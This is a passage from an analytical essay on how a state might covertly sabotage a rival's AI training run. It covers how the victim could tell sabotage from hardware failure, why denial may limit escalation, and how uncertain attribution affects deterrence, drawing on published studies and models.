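Companies often don't look for the exact cause of a failure, because an idle cluster is expensive. ByteDance's system removes whole groups of suspect machines when it can't quickly find the faulty one. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), engineers remove machines that have failed, machines that are slow and some that they merely distrust. Restarting on the same hardware, without removing anything, resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs, according to *Leto* (2026). These practices are sensible, but they may leave A without the evidence it needs by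 the time anyone suspects sabotage.

A target can know where a failure started without knowing why it happened. Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test a diagnostic tool. It identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time, but it could not have determined whether an enemy had tampered with that server.

Each broad kind of interference can look like an accident. Corrupted training data can look like the result of careless data collection. A tampered component can look like a defective one, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that heavy training loads can activate defects that factory tests missed. An insider's change to the code can look like a bug. ByteDance's staff interrupted jobs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, and faults that appear after such changes are hard to trace. Power and cooling systems also fail by accident, but cooling accounted for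 only 2 of the 678 interruptions at Meta, so a cooling failure might attract more attention.

### How suspicious should A be?

Suppose sabotage causes 1 percent of serious faults, and an odd pattern, such as damage to a run and all its saved copies at once, appears in 50 percent of sabotage cases and 2 percent of accidents. If A sees this pattern in a serious fault, the probability of sabotage rises from 1 percent to about 20 percent.

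Out of 10,000 serious faults, 100 are sabotage and 9,900 are accidents. The pattern appears in 50 of the sabotage cases and 198 of the accidents. So when A sees the pattern, the probability of sabotage is 50 out of 248, or about 20 percent. The fault is still probably an accident, even though the pattern is 25 times as likely to appear in a case of sabotage as in an accident.

Odds make it easier to add more evidence. The odds of sabotage start at 1 to 99, and the pattern multiplies them by 0.50/0.02 = 25, which gives 25 to 99. A second, independent fault with the same pattern multiplies them by 25 again, giving 625 to 99, a probability of about 86 percent. Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations, such as the course of the German ships toward Norway, doesn't change the odds, however striking it looks.

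Suppose B had privately told A to stop by a certain date, and the fault occurred in the following week. If 60 percent of sabotage cases would fall in that week but only 10 percent of accidents, the timing multiplies the odds of sabotage by 6. For a single fault that shows the pattern, the odds of sabotage are then 150 to 99, a probability of about 60 percent. If the fault doesn't show the pattern, the probability is only about 3 percent even with the timing, because the pattern is missing from most accidents but from only half of sabotage cases.

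The results depend heavily on how common sabotage is to begin with:

| Share of serious faults caused by sabotage | One odd fault | One odd fault just after the deadline | Two independent odd faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 13% | 38% |
| 1% | 20% | 60% | 86% |
| 5% | 57% | 89% | 97% |

A's engineers and its security service could agree on everything about the fault and still disagree about whether it was sabotage, because they started with different estimates of how likely sabotage was. B's demand is a reason for A to start with a higher estimate. But if A does so because it expects trouble that particular week, it has already taken the timing into account and shouldn't count it again.

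The 86 percent figure also requires the two faults to be independent, and real faults often aren't. The 37 numerical errors at Meta came from seven machines. If an accident that shows the pattern once has a 40 percent chance of showing it again, the second fault multiplies the odds of sabotage by 0.50/0.40 = 1.25, which raises the probability from 20 percent to only 24 percent.

A can also fool itself by searching for odd faults after the fact. If 2 percent of 678 accidental interruptions showed the pattern, engineers would see it about 14 times without any sabotage. An investigator who treated two of those as the only evidence would wrongly conclude that sabotage was 86 percent likely.

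### Delay and warning require different sabotage

Sabotage that B intends as a delay works best if A never notices it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that while the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage. Their confusion helped the attackers gain time, but because of it the damage could not serve as a warning.

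Failures in AI training are also harder to trace when they produce no clear error message. At ByteDance, engineers usually detected a failure with a clear message in about a minute and located it within 15 minutes, but they needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines behind one case of silent corruption. Google's engineers used to lose many hours to such cases and then had to repeat training steps that might have been corrupt. An undetected error may do lasting harm, since even isolated corruption can degrade the finished model, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026).

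A warning has to stand out from these accidents. If B imitates them perfectly, the odd pattern appears in 2 percent of sabotage cases, just as it does in accidents. Seeing the pattern then doesn't help A distinguish sabotage from an accident, so A's estimate stays at 1 percent no matter how often B attacks. B can make the sabotage more recognizable, but A will then look for the damage sooner, repair it and improve its defenses. If B compromises between the two, A may repair the damage quickly and still attribute it to bad luck.

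A might take obvious sabotage as a deliberate warning even if B was just clumsy, since a state that only wants delay has good reason to hide what it did. Jervis pointed out that actions often don't turn out as planned and so convey messages that nobody intended. If A discovers an operation that B meant to keep secret, A may waste weeks trying to work out a demand that B never made.

B could also delay A secretly for a while and then reveal what it had done, which would change how A sees every later fault. Jervis describes an experiment in which people looked at playing cards with the wrong colors, such as red spades. They were slow to recognize the first one but spotted later ones much faster. A's engineers might likewise become better at recognizing sabotage, but they might also start seeing it where there was none. In another experiment Jervis cites, advanced police students saw more violence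 in ambiguous pictures than beginners did.

### What B can do to be understood

If B does want to warn A, it can make the message clearer in several ways, but each makes its denial weaker.

- B can time the sabotage to follow a private demand. Outsiders don't know about the deadline, so the timing is evidence mainly for A. B loses this advantage if A publishes the demand.
- B can repeat the sabotage. This is powerful evidence if the faults are clearly independent, but each attack may leave traces that would convince other governments as well.
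- B can show restraint by damaging only the run it objected to and stopping when A complies. Accidents rarely follow such a pattern. But the narrower the target, the fewer states had a reason to choose it, and A may not notice what B spared.
- B can give a private hint. This makes the demand clear, but A then has B's words and can record or leak them. A hint after the damage comes close to a confession.

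A hint can work even if A rejects it. In one of Schelling's games, two players had to choose the same letter from a list, and one had proposed R just before the referee banned communication. Five of the eight players who had proposed R stuck with it. Eight of the nine who had heard the proposal also chose R, although they had never agreed to it and didn't know whether it would pay their partner more than them. They chose it because it was the only proposal both players had heard.

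A private demand followed by well-timed sabotage is probably B's best option, because it can convince A while giving other governments little evidence. But the demand makes a false alarm more likely. In the example above, if an accident with the odd pattern happened in the week after the deadline, A would be 60 percent sure it was sabotage and might retaliate for something B had only threatened to do.

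## How denial limits escalation

Even if A's cabinet becomes nearly certain that B wrecked the training run, it still has to decide whether to say so. If it accuses B in public, the opposition will ask what the government plans to do, and A's allies will watch how it responds. If it says nothing and B keeps denying the sabotage, A can retaliate mildly, retaliate later or let the matter drop.

*Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), a review of Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018), describes two ways Carson thinks a limited war can get out of control. Hawkish voters and politicians can push a leader to retaliate harder than the leader wants to. Rivals can also misread each other, because each tends to assume the worst. Secrecy helps with both problems because it keeps the hawks uninformed and shows the rival that the attacker would rather avoid an open challenge.

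Carson borrowed from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theater where people play their parts in front of an audience and relax backstage. In a limited war, the audience is the public and other outsiders, who see both sides respecting certain limits. Backstage, the two sides break some of those limits, and each can see the other doing so because both are actors in the play.

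A government that catches its rival acting covertly often keeps quiet, even though exposing the rival could be a propaganda victory. Carson's *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) calls this "tacit collusion", because the two governments protect each other's secret without agreeing to do so. In an interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson* (2019), he gave two reasons for this restraint. Exposure brings domestic pressure into the conflict, and it signals to the rival that the exposing government doesn't care much about keeping the war limited.

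### The air war over Korea

Carson's main example is the Korean War. The Soviet Union was officially not fighting in it, but secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly fighters and operate anti-aircraft defenses. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until the spring of 1953, as the political scientist John Schuessler recounts in H-Diplo/ISSF's roundtable. According to Soviet records, these crews shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. Air forces tend to overcount their victories, but even a fraction of that number would have been a serious loss to explain to the American public.

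American intelligence quickly noticed the Soviet intervention. In memos from late 1951 and early 1952, which Winter-Levy quotes, the agencies concluded that the United Nations forces and the Soviet Union were in a "de facto air war". The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved and were flying more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions. American officials had foreseen such an intervention, and they tracked the casualties it caused.

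President Harry Truman's administration didn't tell the public any of this, and the secret held until the government declassified a wave of intelligence documents about half a century later. Carson attributes the secrecy to both governments' fear of a wider war. If Truman had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, he would have had to explain why the United States wasn't striking back at the Soviet Union. Moscow had good reason to expect that the Americans would detect its pilots, so it was relying on Washington to see the advantage of keeping quiet.

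China's part in the same war shows that a state cannot always achieve its goal deniably. By October 1950, UN forces had overrun North Korea, and American troops near the Chinese border threatened China. Dan Reiter, another contributor to the roundtable, points out that a force small enough to hide could not have driven them off the peninsula. China therefore sent an army too large to hide, even though this risked American attacks on Chinese territory. Sabotage of a training run is much easier to hide than an army, so B would not face China's problem.

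Schuessler reports that Carson's theory correctly explained both what governments did and why in 12 of the book's 16 interventions. All 16 took place during wars, however, and Carson told E-International Relations that other considerations often drive secrecy in peacetime operations. Applying the theory to AI sabotage between countries at peace goes beyond what he tested.

Collusion is also far from universal. *Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller 2024) points out that many victims are eager to name their attacker. Estonia publicly blamed Russia for a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, and Ukraine released photographs to expose the Russian intervention in its east. A weak country that wants help from its allies has little reason to keep an attack quiet, unlike a superpower that fears being dragged into a war.

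### Why deny what everyone knows?

Secrecy from the public explains Korea, but it can't explain a denial that the public can see through. Reiter asked why "the fig leaf of public denial" matters when everybody knows what is going on and the government responsible all but admits it. Carson answers that refusing to admit the obvious shows a continuing commitment to keeping the war limited. Reiter thought there must be a deeper explanation, perhaps the same one that explains why a politician's supporters overlook a scandal as long as the politician keeps denying it.

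Denial also limits escalation for a legal reason. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state refuses to admit can't serve as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law. If B admitted wrecking the run and A let it pass, other states might cite the episode as a precedent. But few voters think about customary law, so this doesn't explain why a transparent denial would calm the public.

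In a reply to Reiter, Carson suggested using experiments to study how people react to open secrets. Bloch and McManus (2024) ran such experiments on nominally covert acts in *Denying the Obvious*. They tested three reasons why a denial that contradicts the evidence might still reduce the demand for retaliation.

A denial can limit escalation by letting the attacked country hold back with less damage to its reputation. A professor who bans outside reading can more easily ignore a student looking at a phone, which the professor may not have noticed, than a student holding up a newspaper. Similarly, a country that doesn't respond to an openly admitted attack may look weak, but if the attacker denies it, the country can pretend not to know who was responsible. A denial may also make the attack less humiliating, since the attacker isn't boasting about it. And some people may believe the denial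 because they distrust the government or the news media, or don't want a war.

### Three experiments with sunken ships

Bloch and McManus gave Americans a fictional news report in which someone attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two of them. In the first experiment, 954 people read that, according to independent observers, the attacking ships looked like Iranian naval vessels. One group also read that Iran's foreign minister had claimed responsibility, and the other that the minister had denied any involvement. Everyone rated four possible responses: public condemnation, economic sanctions, airstrikes, and a declaration of war followed by an invasion.

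The denial cut the preference for escalation by nearly 14 points on a combined scale from 0 to 100. Support for an airstrike fell by 22 percent and support for war by 19 percent. These percentages are drops in the average rating on a five-point scale, not the share of people who changed their minds.

The second experiment, with 477 people, replaced Iran with Qatar, which has friendlier relations with the United States. The effect was about 50 percent larger. The third, with 492 people, went back to Iran but made the evidence much stronger. Sailors on several ships identified the attackers, the US government released satellite images, and foreign intelligence and independent reporters found evidence that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack. The effect shrank to less than a quarter of its original size and narrowly missed the standard of proof that Bloch and McManus had set in advance. Among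 the individual responses, support for condemnation and sanctions still fell by a statistically significant amount, but support for airstrikes and war did not.

Bloch and McManus then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect came from each of the three reasons. For example, they measured how much the denial changed people's certainty about who was responsible, and how closely that certainty correlated with their wish to retaliate. The table gives the estimates in points on the 100-point scale.

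| Experiment | Total effect of denial | Through doubt | Through reputation | Through insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, some evidence | −14 | −4.4 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| Qatar, some evidence | −20 | −12.1 | −4.7 | −2.0 |
| Iran, strong evidence | −3 (uncertain) | −5.3 | −1.7 | −0.8 (uncertain) |

Doubt was the most important reason in the first two experiments, accounting for 32 percent of the effect with Iran and 60 percent with Qatar. Reputation accounted for 22 and 23 percent, and insult for 10 percent each time. These shares are less certain than the overall effects. Bloch and McManus assigned the denial at random but couldn't do the same with doubt or wounded pride, which they asked about only after people had chosen a response. Someone who had just rejected an airstrike might have understated the damage to America's reputation to justify that choice.

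The last row of the table is the most relevant to Reiter's question. Some people doubted Iran's guilt even after seeing satellite images, and their doubt lowered the demand for retaliation by about 5 points. Apart from doubt, the denial seems to have raised that demand by nearly 3 points, which could be chance or could mean that people who recognize a lie resent it. In the first experiment, by contrast, nearly 10 points of the 14-point drop did not come from doubt, so the denial also calmed people for other reasons, such as reputation. A denial may therefore restrain some people who don't believe it, but there was little sign of this in the third experiment, where the proof was very strong.

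Bloch and McManus note that the third experiment offered more evidence than the public usually gets. Real cases may therefore look more like the first experiment. A wrecked training run surely would, because most voters can recognize a warship in a photograph but would have to take an expert's word for what happened inside a data center.

### Why other experiments disagree

Pischedda and Cheon (2023), in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, are more skeptical that denial limits escalation. In their experiment, Americans read a scenario in which Russia warned of unpredictable consequences if NATO kept arming Ukraine. An explosion then hit a NATO base in Poland that handled the weapons, and intelligence agencies and independent analysts named Russia as the likely culprit. Whether Russia admitted or denied the attack made no significant difference to participants' support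 for an airstrike or a war against Russia.

The most important difference is probably who the attacker is. Many Americans would consider bombing Iran after it sank two ships, so a denial can change a lot of minds. Far fewer want to bomb a country with thousands of nuclear weapons, whether or not it denies the attack. Bloch and McManus expected denial to have a smaller effect against strong attackers for this reason. The Russian warning probably mattered too. Like the ambassador's warning to A's cabinet, it gave people a motive and a suspect before the explosion. That left less room for doubt, and doubt had the largest effect of the three reasons in the Persian Gulf experiments.

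Pischedda and Cheon also found that people were less willing to comply with the attacker's demands when an attack went unclaimed. If that holds for governments, B could lose some of the influence it wanted to gain from the sabotage if it denied responsibility, without making retaliation less likely.

*Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin 2023) found that a covert attack was less likely to lead to demands for retaliation. This is consistent with Bloch and McManus, but it doesn't test the effect of a denial. The study varied how certain the victim's government was about who had attacked and how soon it could tell, and the accused government never responded. It therefore shows that doubt restrains people but leaves open whether a denial creates doubt. In an experiment with 2,025 Americans, *Cyberattacks and public opinion* also found less support for retaliation when the attacker's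 identity was less certain. The effect was stronger when the suspect was a diplomatic ally, which fits the larger effect that Bloch and McManus found for Qatar. Americans would therefore give China less benefit of the doubt than they gave Qatar.

### From voters to officials

The participants in all these experiments were ordinary Americans who, unlike A's cabinet, had no secret intelligence and no responsibility for the outcome. Bloch and McManus expect officials to have less doubt than the public, but to care at least as much about reputation and insults. If so, denial would still restrain officials somewhat. But in the experiment with strong evidence, which comes closest to what a well-informed official would see, reputation lowered the demand for escalation by less than 2 points, and insult had no clear effect.

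But access to intelligence doesn't always bring certainty. After suicide bombers attacked the American destroyer USS Cole in 2000, the US government suspected al Qaeda, which had not claimed the attack. Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush decided against retaliating because they lacked firm proof, according to Pischedda and colleagues.

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed a group closer to the people who carry out retaliation, 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. The cadets read about a cyber or physical attack in Somalia whose casualties included four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no known sponsor. Sukin and Hedgecock treated cyberattacks and attacks by insurgents as more deniable.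 They counted a response as escalation if it answered a cyberattack with physical force or answered an insurgent attack by targeting the state behind the insurgents.

By that measure, 41 percent of the cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5 percent after a physical one. But they rarely escalated far. When the Iranian army attacked, 27 percent wanted a physical attack on Iran. When the Iranian-sponsored group attacked, only 7 percent did, even though 71 percent of the cadets who read that version thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniability makes escalation more likely but less intense. Several cadets explained they wanted to discourage another attack without starting a larger conflict.

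Part of this result comes from how the study counts escalation. A cadet responding to a physical attack by Iran had no way to escalate, because a physical attack on Iran was already the strongest option on the list. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge this and compare the cadets' answers with random choices. After a cyberattack by Iranian-backed insurgents, the cadets escalated 54 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for random choices. After a physical attack by the same group, they escalated 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for random choices. So the list of options doesn't fully explain the pattern. But nobody in the scenario denied anything, and a cyberattack differs from a physical one in many ways besides being easier to deny. The study is better evidence of how future officers respond to different kinds of attack than of the effect of a denial.

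A and B still have reason to worry about small steps. If A's officials think like the cadets, they might answer the sabotage with something a little more severe, such as damaging equipment at one of B's data centers, but they would be unlikely to bomb B's capital. If A did damage the equipment, B would face the same decision about how to respond.

### Great powers and larger losses

The Korean air war is encouraging because it stayed limited even though it involved two nuclear powers and cost many lives. But Schuessler argues that Carson's cases stayed limited because the stakes were moderate. The major powers cared enough to intervene but could accept losing. He does not expect the United States and China to fight in secret over Taiwan, where the stakes are high for both. A government has less reason to hold back once losing seems as bad as a wider war.

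The same distinction matters for a training run. If A thinks it has lost only seven weeks of computing and some expensive chips, it can treat the loss like that of two sunken tankers. If A thinks the run would have led to superintelligence, and that B may now get there first, the loss looks more like Taiwan. B's denial would be equally plausible in both cases, but in the second A would have little use for it as an excuse not to escalate.

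A would also find it harder to keep the secret than Truman did. The American government controlled most of what the public knew about the air battles over Korea. In A's case the victim is a company, with investors who want to know why its largest project failed and engineers who may talk to reporters. Winter-Levy notes that commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators had already made covert programs harder to hide by 2019, and AI tools for identifying attackers may make it harder still. But A has a cover story that Truman lacked. Large training runs often fail, so the company could blame the hardware.

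Even a successful cover-up hurts a leader politically. In the roundtable, Jessica Weeks points out that a democratic leader who secretly responds to a threat will look passive, and the opposition will exploit this. Voters may also be angry if they later learn the truth. Carson replies that a president can privately brief hawkish legislators to show them that the government is acting. That might satisfy a committee, but each person briefed could leak the secret.

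Weeks thinks autocrats find all of this easier. If she is right, collusion would favor China over the United States, since Beijing could conceal American sabotage from its own people more reliably than Washington could conceal Chinese sabotage. But Carson points out that both democracies and dictatorships have kept their rivals' secrets. Bloch and McManus see political polarization as another American weakness. The less people trust their government and the news media, the more of them will believe a foreign denial. Convincing AI fakes may also lead them to distrust real evidence.

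Denial may work best on third countries. Pischedda and colleagues had people read about a terrorist attack, either on their own country or on another, that a fictional armed group had probably carried out. The evidence was the same in both cases, but people whose own country was attacked were much more likely to blame the group with confidence, partly because they were angrier. B's denial could therefore convince nobody in A and still leave A's allies unsure enough to refuse to join sanctions.

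### If denial makes sabotage safer

If denial protects attackers from retaliation, they have less reason to hold back. Carson told E-International Relations that collusion probably creates "something of a moral hazard". In insurance, moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the loss. Similarly, a government that expects its rival to cover for it may be more willing to intervene.

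Denial can raise the total danger even as it makes each act safer. Suppose, for illustration, that an open act of sabotage has a 5 percent chance of starting a war and a denied one has a 1 percent chance. If B commits three denied acts instead of one open one, the risk of war falls from 5 percent to about 3 percent. With five denied acts, the risk is almost the same as for the single open one, and with ten it is nearly 10 percent. This assumes that each denied act carries the same risk. In reality, A might get used to the sabotage, which would make later acts less risky, or lose patience, which would make them more risky.

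Carson notes that a victim can retaliate covertly, so A can still punish B without exposing anyone. But if B can't be sure that A was responsible, B may not connect the retaliation with its own sabotage. If B does connect them, it may strike again.

Russia's recent sabotage in Europe may be an example of moral hazard. *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas* (Troitskiy, 2026) describes the damage to undersea cables in the Baltic as deniable warnings that let Western governments comply without anyone noticing. Those governments face a dilemma over whether to play such incidents down. *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (Jones, 2025) reports that the number of Russian attacks nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while Western countries concentrated on defensive measures such as sharing intelligence and protecting infrastructure. Moral hazard would predict this increase, but Russia also wanted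 the West to stop supplying Ukraine in the war, so it might have attacked more often anyway.

A's cabinet would face a similar problem after the collapsed run. It could probably avoid a crisis that month by blaming the hardware, but B might conclude that it can wreck the next run with just as few consequences.

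## Deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

State A could try to prevent the next act of sabotage by punishing this one. But A has more than one suspect, and the threat of punishment deters B only if B expects A to blame the right state. Baliga and colleagues modeled this problem with cyberattacks in mind, but their model applies to any attack that the victim might miss or blame on the wrong party, including sabotage of a training run.

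Earlier writers had seen that doubt about who attacked weakens deterrence, since a penalty imposed only half the time deters half as much. Baliga and colleagues showed that such doubt also lets one state's aggression affect how safely the other suspects can attack.

### How the model works

One defender faces *n* potential attackers. With probability γ, one of them, picked at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. Otherwise nobody does. The defender sees only a signal, which represents all its evidence, such as the systems the attacker chose, the servers involved and the style of the code. One possible signal is "business as usual."

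The signal can mislead the defender, who may miss an attack, raise a false alarm or misidentify the attacker. The Democratic National Committee raised a false alarm in 2018 when it told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. The intruders were hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to imitate Russians. The Pentagon made a more dangerous mistake in 1998 when it misidentified the source of intrusions in its networks. It traced them to Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team there. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

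In the model, each attacker privately knows what it would gain from an attack, measured on a scale where the harm of retaliation is 1. A state with a gain of 0.3 will attack only if doing so raises its risk of retaliation by less than 30 percentage points.

The defender loses *K* when someone attacks it. It recovers *y* by retaliating against the guilty state, because retaliation may stop the attack, build a reputation or satisfy an angry public. If it retaliates against an innocent state, it gets *y* − 1, which is a loss. Since *y* is always smaller than *K*, the defender would rather not be attacked. If it believes a suspect is guilty with probability β, the expected value of retaliating is β*y* + (1 − β)(*y* − 1), or *y* − (1 − β). So the defender retaliates when *y* is greater than 1 − β, the probability that the suspect is innocent. If it is 70 percent sure of the suspect's guilt, it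 needs a benefit of more than 0.30.

The defender works out its belief that attacker *i* is guilty, after seeing signal *s*, with Bayes' rule:

βᵢ(s) = γ pᵢ πᵢ(s) / [ n π₀(s) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ (πⱼ(s) − π₀(s)) ]

- pᵢ is the probability that *i* attacks when it has the opportunity.
- πᵢ(s) is the probability of seeing signal *s* if *i* attacked.
- π₀(s) is the probability of seeing it if nobody attacked.
- Σⱼ means adding up over all the potential attackers.

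The numerator measures how often *i* attacks and leaves this evidence, and the denominator measures how often the evidence appears for any reason. The π terms depend on forensics, but the *p* terms are expectations about how states behave. In 1998 the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, so it already had a suspect when the evidence led to the Middle East.

### An example with two suspects

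Suppose A is the defender and has two suspects, B and C, where C is the third state that would welcome a quarrel. Let γ be 0.8. Evidence that "looks like B" appears with probability 0.6 if B attacked, 0.2 if C attacked and 0.05 if nobody did. B uses half of its opportunities to attack, and C uses a fifth. A's belief in B's guilt is then

(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6) / (2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × [0.5 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.15]) = 0.24 / 0.344, or about 70 percent.

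In 1,000 rounds, B attacks 200 times and C attacks 80 times. Evidence pointing to B appears 120 times after an attack by B, 16 times after an attack by C and 36 times when nobody attacked. So when this evidence appears, B is guilty in 120 of 172 cases, C is guilty in 16, or about 9 percent, and the other 36 are false alarms.

If B becomes more aggressive and uses 80 percent of its opportunities, A's belief in B's guilt rises to about 81 percent and its belief in C's guilt falls to about 7 percent, even though C has not changed its behavior.

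The table adds a second kind of evidence, "looks like C," with the same probabilities reversed.

| How often B and C attack | Evidence | B is guilty | C is guilty | Nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B 50%, C 20% | Looks like B | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| B 50%, C 20% | Looks like C | 32% | 39% | 29% |
| B 80%, C 20% | Looks like B | 81% | 7% | 13% |
| B 80%, C 20% | Looks like C | 45% | 34% | 21% |
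| B 100%, C 40% | Looks like B | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| B 100%, C 40% | Looks like C | 40% | 48% | 11% |

### Why one aggressive state emboldens the others

C is most at risk of being blamed when the evidence looks like C's work. If B attacks half the time, such evidence makes C the leading suspect, with a 39 percent probability of being the attacker. If B attacks 80 percent of the time, the same evidence gives C a 34 percent probability, and B becomes the leading suspect.

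Suppose A's benefit from retaliating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.75. As B becomes more aggressive, the chance that A retaliates against C when the evidence points to C falls from about 18 percent to 12 percent. An attack by C makes that evidence 55 percentage points more likely, so attacking now adds about 6.5 points to C's risk of retaliation, down from about 10. C will therefore attack for smaller gains than before. As C attacks more, A in turn suspects B less, so B has less retaliation to fear.

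In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga said that the United States had come to expect Russian hacking and that "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia."

This does not spiral in Baliga and colleagues' model. They proved that the model has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies from which nobody wants to depart, so the same group of states cannot have both a quiet stable pattern and a violent one. Some models of crime waves do allow both, because a rise in crime overstretches the police and makes further crime safer. In Baliga and colleagues' model, suspicion depends on how often each state attacks compared with the others. If B and C both double their attack rates, as in the last two rows of the table, neither becomes less suspect relative to the other, and false alarms make up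 a smaller share of the evidence, so both become more suspect overall and face more retaliation.

The proof generalizes this. If there were two equilibria, some state's attack rate would rise by the largest proportion from one to the other. That state would become at least as suspect after every signal, so A would retaliate against it at least as often. It would then have no reason to attack more, so the second equilibrium can't exist.

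For the same reason, the defender can't safely ignore a quiet state. If A blamed everything on B, C could attack without being punished. An American government that watched only China would give other states a chance to attack, and their attacks would then make it harder to tell when China was guilty. This matters more for AI if many states could wreck a frontier training run. If only B has the skill, it can't easily pass its attacks off as C's and has to make them look like hardware failures instead.

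### Pretending to be someone else

So far C has benefited from B's reputation without imitating B. Baliga and colleagues also considered an attacker that can run a false flag operation. They let only one state imitate others, because if every state could, the model would have several equilibria that differed only in whom the imitators chose to imitate.

They found that, other things being equal, the imitator prefers to pose as a state that is aggressive and easy to imitate. Less obviously, it also prefers a state whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. When such a state attacks, the evidence usually points to it alone, so evidence against it is unusually convincing and draws suspicion away from the imitator.

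Russia's choice of whom to impersonate fits the part about aggression. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. Russian hackers also used Iranian tools to break into organizations in the Middle East. Investigators solved these cases, but successful false flags remain attributed to the wrong attacker, so nobody can say how common they are.

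In the example with two suspects, suppose C learns to imitate B perfectly. An attack by C now appears to come from B with probability 0.6 and from C with probability 0.2. If A knows that C can do this, then when an attack appears to come from B, A is 59 percent sure of B's guilt, down from 70 percent, and 24 percent sure of C's. A's benefit from retaliating never exceeds 0.75, so A must be more than 25 percent sure of a suspect's guilt before it retaliates, and C is safe at its current attack rate. C would then attack more often, until A suspected it enough to consider retaliating.

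B also benefits, because if A believes that someone wants to frame B, A has a reason to doubt evidence against B. B can then deny real sabotage more easily. This may help explain American caution toward China. In the early 2000s, hackers whom experts linked to China stole data from American military networks, including software for planning Air Force flights. Washington did not retaliate, and Baliga and colleagues think a key reason was that China's reputation makes it an attractive disguise for others.

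### Stronger and weaker ways to retaliate

A might answer sabotage with sanctions, a cyberattack or bombs. In the model, adding a more destructive option always improves deterrence, because A either ignores it or uses it in place of something milder, but adding a less destructive option can make deterrence worse.

Suppose A has one strong response to an attack. It does damage of 1 to the target and gives A a benefit of 0.5 whether or not the target is guilty, but costs A 1 if the target is innocent. A uses it whenever it is more than 50 percent sure of the target's guilt. Then A acquires a mild response that does damage of only 0.2, with a benefit of 0.4 and a cost of 0.5 if the target is innocent. A now prefers the mild response whenever it is between 20 and 80 percent sure. If A is 70 percent sure that B attacked, B used to face the strong response and now faces one a fifth as harmful.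 If A is 39 percent sure that C attacked, C used to face no response and now faces the mild one. The mild option can therefore weaken or strengthen deterrence, and A might do better by promising never to use it.

Baliga and colleagues see this as some support for the American nuclear policy of 2018, which for the first time allowed a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack. They acknowledge that the model leaves out other objections, such as the danger of making nuclear first use seem normal. A more basic problem is that nobody in the model can hit back after A retaliates, which makes bombing B's data centers look like a much better deterrent. Real governments use mild responses partly to avoid provoking a counterattack, and the West Point cadets kept their escalation small for the same reason.

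### Deciding in advance

Once an attack has happened, A can no longer deter it, so A weighs the benefit of retaliating against the risk of hitting the wrong state and ignores how a reputation for retaliating would have affected attackers earlier. Baliga and colleagues show that if A can commit to a policy in advance, every potential attacker attacks less often. A government might do this by publishing a doctrine or by giving commanders authority to respond without asking for approval.

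The best policy is tougher after some signals but can be milder after others. In one of their examples, the attacker has an opportunity half the time, and the defender may see weak or strong evidence. Weak evidence is equally likely whether or not an attack took place, so it doesn't change the defender's estimate of whether one did. Without a policy, the attacker uses every opportunity. The defender is therefore 50 percent sure of an attack after weak evidence, and it retaliates half the time after either kind. With the best policy, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. This stops the attacker whenever its gain is small. Attacks become rarer, so weak evidence is more likely to be a false alarm, and the defender has good reason to ignore it.

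This counts against a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence because an attacker can choose it. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that leaders should react very strongly when the evidence meets a standard of proof, but hold back when it is noisy, because others may be exploiting their policy.

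A should also aim its threats at the states that respond to them most, which may not be the most aggressive ones. Slightly raising the risk of retaliation might deter a state that is nearly indifferent about attacking, but it won't deter one that is determined to attack regardless. Threats also work better against states whose attacks are easy to identify.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a state commit to a rule for showing resolve, rather than to retaliation, before it knows how resolved it will be. The rule assigns a visible, costly action to each level of resolve, and the state remains free to fight or back down. Because the rule already keeps a half-hearted state from imitating a resolved one, even a slightly costly action can work as long as others can see it. If the state is probably resolved, the best rule reverses the usual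 signal, so that the unresolved state takes the costly action and the resolved one does nothing.

Sawada and colleagues suggest enforcing such a rule through laws or automated systems. A government seems very unlikely to obey a rule that made it announce its own weakness during a crisis. The rival also has to know about the rule, so it would be of little use to a state that wants to deny having sent any signal.

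### Boasts that nobody can check

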